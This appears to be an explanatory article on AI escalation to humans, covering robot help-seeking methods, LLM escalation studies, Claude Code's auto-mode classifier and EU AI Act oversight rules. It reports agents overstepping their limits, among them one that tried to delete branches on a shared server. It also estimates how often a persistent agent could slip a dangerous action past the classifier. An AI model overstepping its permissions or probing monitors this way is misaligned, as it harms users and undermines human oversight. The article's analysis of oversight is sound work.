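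Mozannar and Sontag train a system simultaneously to classify cases and to choose which ones to hand over to a person. If that person is a radiologist who is good at common conditions, a simple model can concentrate on rare ones instead of being mediocre at both. The method needs examples of the person's past decisions, which may come from an unusually good or bad period. If the radiologist made those decisions while well rested, the system will hand over too many cases at the end of a long shift.

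### How KnowNo decides when a robot needs help

If someone asks a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot needs to find out which one they mean. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such cases called KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns unreliable confidence scores into a list of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

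The developers collect a few hundred example situations (400 in these experiments) and label the right action in each. A language model proposes several actions for each situation, adds "an option not listed here" and scores every option. The developers then find a cut-off that the right option's score would meet in, say, 85% of new situations. In use, the robot keeps every option that meets the cut-off. It acts if only one remains and otherwise asks a person to choose.

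For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues set the cut-off using the lowest score the right option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. In one experiment, a robot arm had to sort toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps at which the robot asked | Tasks in which it asked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
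| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler method using the same scores | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo reduced how much help the robot needed, but it still asked for help in almost every task. The method controls the success rate but not the number of requests, so the robot asks more often when its language model is worse. In planning for a kitchen robot, the help rate was 67% with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, although both met the success target. With so many requests, a real supervisor might start answering without thinking.

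The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If people chose the wrong action in 10% of the kitchen tasks in which the robot asked, the success rate could fall by up to about 7 percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the examples and that the robot has described the scene correctly. If the robot fails to notice the second bowl, it has no reason to ask which one to use. The success rate also counts picking the wrong snack and putting a metal bowl in the microwave as equal failures.

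### Asking within a budget

A supervisor who is also doing other work may want to limit interruptions. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor set a target for how often the robot asks for help, such as 1% of time steps. The system scores each situation for novelty and risk. Novelty is how much several copies of the robot's model, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about what to do. Risk is the estimated chance that the robot will fail to complete the task.

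With a 1% budget, the robot asks for help when either score is higher than in 99% of the situations it has encountered. The person then controls the robot until its risk is below the median and its own choices are close to the person's. This stricter condition for returning control prevents the robot from asking again a moment later.

In a simulation, a robot had to place a ring over a cylinder. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 after training with HG-DAgger, in which the person decides when to step in. In a separate test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. Participants also played a memory game between requests for help. They found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 21 with the next-best system that asked for help.

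The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the help lasts. In the ring simulation, people made 42% of the moves during ThriftyDAgger's training and only 17% during HG-DAgger's. The robot also exceeded its 1% target, because novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%. The larger problem is that a 1% budget is too high if nothing dangerous is happening and too low if 5% of situations are dangerous.

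When many robots share a few supervisors, the system also has to decide which robot gets help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score at every step and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

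Their best version sends people to stuck robots first, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, it leaves stuck robots alone so that people can teach the others. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, it achieved up to 8.8 times as much successful work per unit of human time as the alternatives. With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small.

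The simulated supervisors were trained programs that understood every situation and switched between robots instantly. Real remote staff need time to understand a scene, and Waymo has only about one worker on duty for every 43 cars. Hoque and colleagues also found that uncertainty was a less useful signal with real people. If a robot can push a block equally well from two sides, people may choose either, so the model is uncertain even though both choices are fine. Ranking by uncertainty also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do. A robot unsure which of two boxes to lift could get help before a robot that is slightly unsure whether a person is standing behind it.

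### Do language models know when to ask?

Language models differ greatly in how readily they escalate a decision to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers estimated the rule accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family.

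Without the accuracy information, the models had to rely on their own confidence, and they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. An accurate overall estimate can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some decisions about toxic comments.

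The researchers then tested a case where the penalty for a wrong decision was four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time at first, and 87.1% when told the penalties and given more time to reason. A small model fine-tuned to write out the calculation was right almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. But when the researchers removed the accuracy information, it made up figures and was right only about 84% of the time. A model can evidently learn this calculation, but a coding agent would also have to estimate the chance that a command is harmful.

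Other recent systems escalate to a stronger model instead of a person. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent decides whether to hand over the rest of a task to a senior one. It does so if its estimated chance of success falls below:

q − γ/L + (remaining steps × κ)/L

Here q is the senior agent's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over, L is the cost of failure and κ is the cost of each further step by the junior agent. If q is 95%, a handover costs $5, a failure costs $100 and each step costs 50 cents, the threshold is 95% with ten steps left and 90% with none left. The junior agent should hand over more readily early on, because doing so saves the cost of the remaining steps.

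*LEASH* (2026) sets a budget for the share of tasks that a computer-operating agent hands over. It checks for an ambiguous instruction at the start of each task and for signs of failure during it. With a 20% budget, for example, the first check could flag 10% of tasks and the second 11% of the rest. *LEASH* sets the second threshold using the highest risk score in each task, because one high score is enough to trigger a handover. If it instead flagged the riskiest 1% of steps, and these were spread randomly, about 39% of 50-step tasks would contain a flagged step.

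A stronger model doesn't get tired, and asking it is usually less disruptive than interrupting a person. But it may make the same mistakes as the weaker one, and it can't tell which bowl the user meant if the user never said.

### Claude Code's auto mode

For many Claude Code users, an automatic check called auto mode has replaced most permission requests. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, while a language model classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and access to outside services.

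The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or stops if no user is present.

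By the earlier formula, if an automatic check costs one cent, catches 83% of harmful actions and rarely blocks a harmless one, it is worth running on any action with more than a 1 in 830,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss. A company might therefore check nearly every command automatically but ask a person about only a few.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, compared with 13.6% for people. It blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people refused only 6 that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or just under 90%, so human review added almost nothing to auto mode on these commands.

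The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which its agent had gone too far in an employee's session. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The agent could settle this by asking the user, whereas a more powerful classifier might still lack the information to decide.

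Among the flagged sessions discussed earlier, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes, and people who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems. The result also depends on what share of sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto-mode sessions, reversing the result. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

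The return to manual approval protects against an agent that keeps trying, but not against a single dangerous action that the classifier misses. Even a persistent agent could get through. If the classifier independently missed 17% of dangerous attempts, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because similar attempts would probably succeed or fail together. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

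### What should people review?

Reviewing a plan can be cheaper than reviewing every command. If a plan contains 16 decisions and takes $2 of someone's time to read, the review costs 12.5 cents per decision, compared with 50 cents for each separate request. Users of Claude Code also reject plans far more often than individual requests, although a plan gives them more to object to. But a plan can leave out important details. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a project), and it tried to delete copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. A plan that repeated the words "clean up old branches" would not have revealed the problem, so an agent should still ask before a step it can't undo.

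Grading actions by how easily someone can reverse them puts the loss L at the centre of the decision. With a catch rate of 17% and a cost of 50 cents per request, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Possible harm | Assumed loss | Ask if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a temporary file | $1 | Never ask |
| Losing a few hours of unsaved work | $100 | 1 in 34 |
| Deleting records from a live database | $10,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
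| Publishing a company's source code | $1,000,000 | 1 in 340,000 |

Auto mode uses a rough version of this grading by allowing edits inside a project because programmers can usually restore earlier versions. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) similarly requires a small model to be more confident before it changes or destroys something than before it reads. If the model isn't confident enough, it can check its work or hand the step to a larger model.

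Reversibility depends on the circumstances, though. Resetting a project to its last saved version is harmless if nothing has changed since, but it can destroy a day's work if something has. Publishing a file deletes nothing, but it can't be fully undone once people have read the file. People may also disagree about risk. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. A company may therefore need to let users set their own limits for moderate risks and keep fixed rules for the worst ones.

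A company that sends requests to people also needs to measure their catch rate. It can do this by planting test items, as airports do. A coding agent could display a dangerous command in place of a harmless one and reveal the test after the user answers. It should never run the displayed command, even if the user approves it. The company could put the measured catch rate into the formula, and change the threshold or the supervisor's workload if the rate fell.

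If one person's true catch rate is about 17%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points would take around 217 of these tests, or about seven months at one a day. A company could measure the average sooner by combining results from many people, but this would hide differences between them. The company would also need to keep changing the tests so that people didn't learn to recognise the fakes.

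Other signs of inattention are available immediately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or stop requesting more information when the stakes rise. Faster reviews could also mean that someone has become better at the job, so these signs are most useful for deciding whom to test more often. The paper also suggests moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue.

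### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reject or reverse the output and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

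None of this applies yet, because an EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Stand-alone systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have duties, including providing competent human oversight, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

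Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of harmful actions that a supervisor must catch, or specify how often a system should ask for approval. A system with a stop button and a warning about automation bias could satisfy much of the article's wording even if its supervisor approved nearly every harmful action, although a regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective. Testing the supervisor with planted examples of harmful actions would give the provider and the regulator some evidence of whether it is.

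The article will also have little direct effect on the systems described so far. The Act excludes AI used solely for military purposes and leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle-safety laws. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, even if it can delete a company's database.
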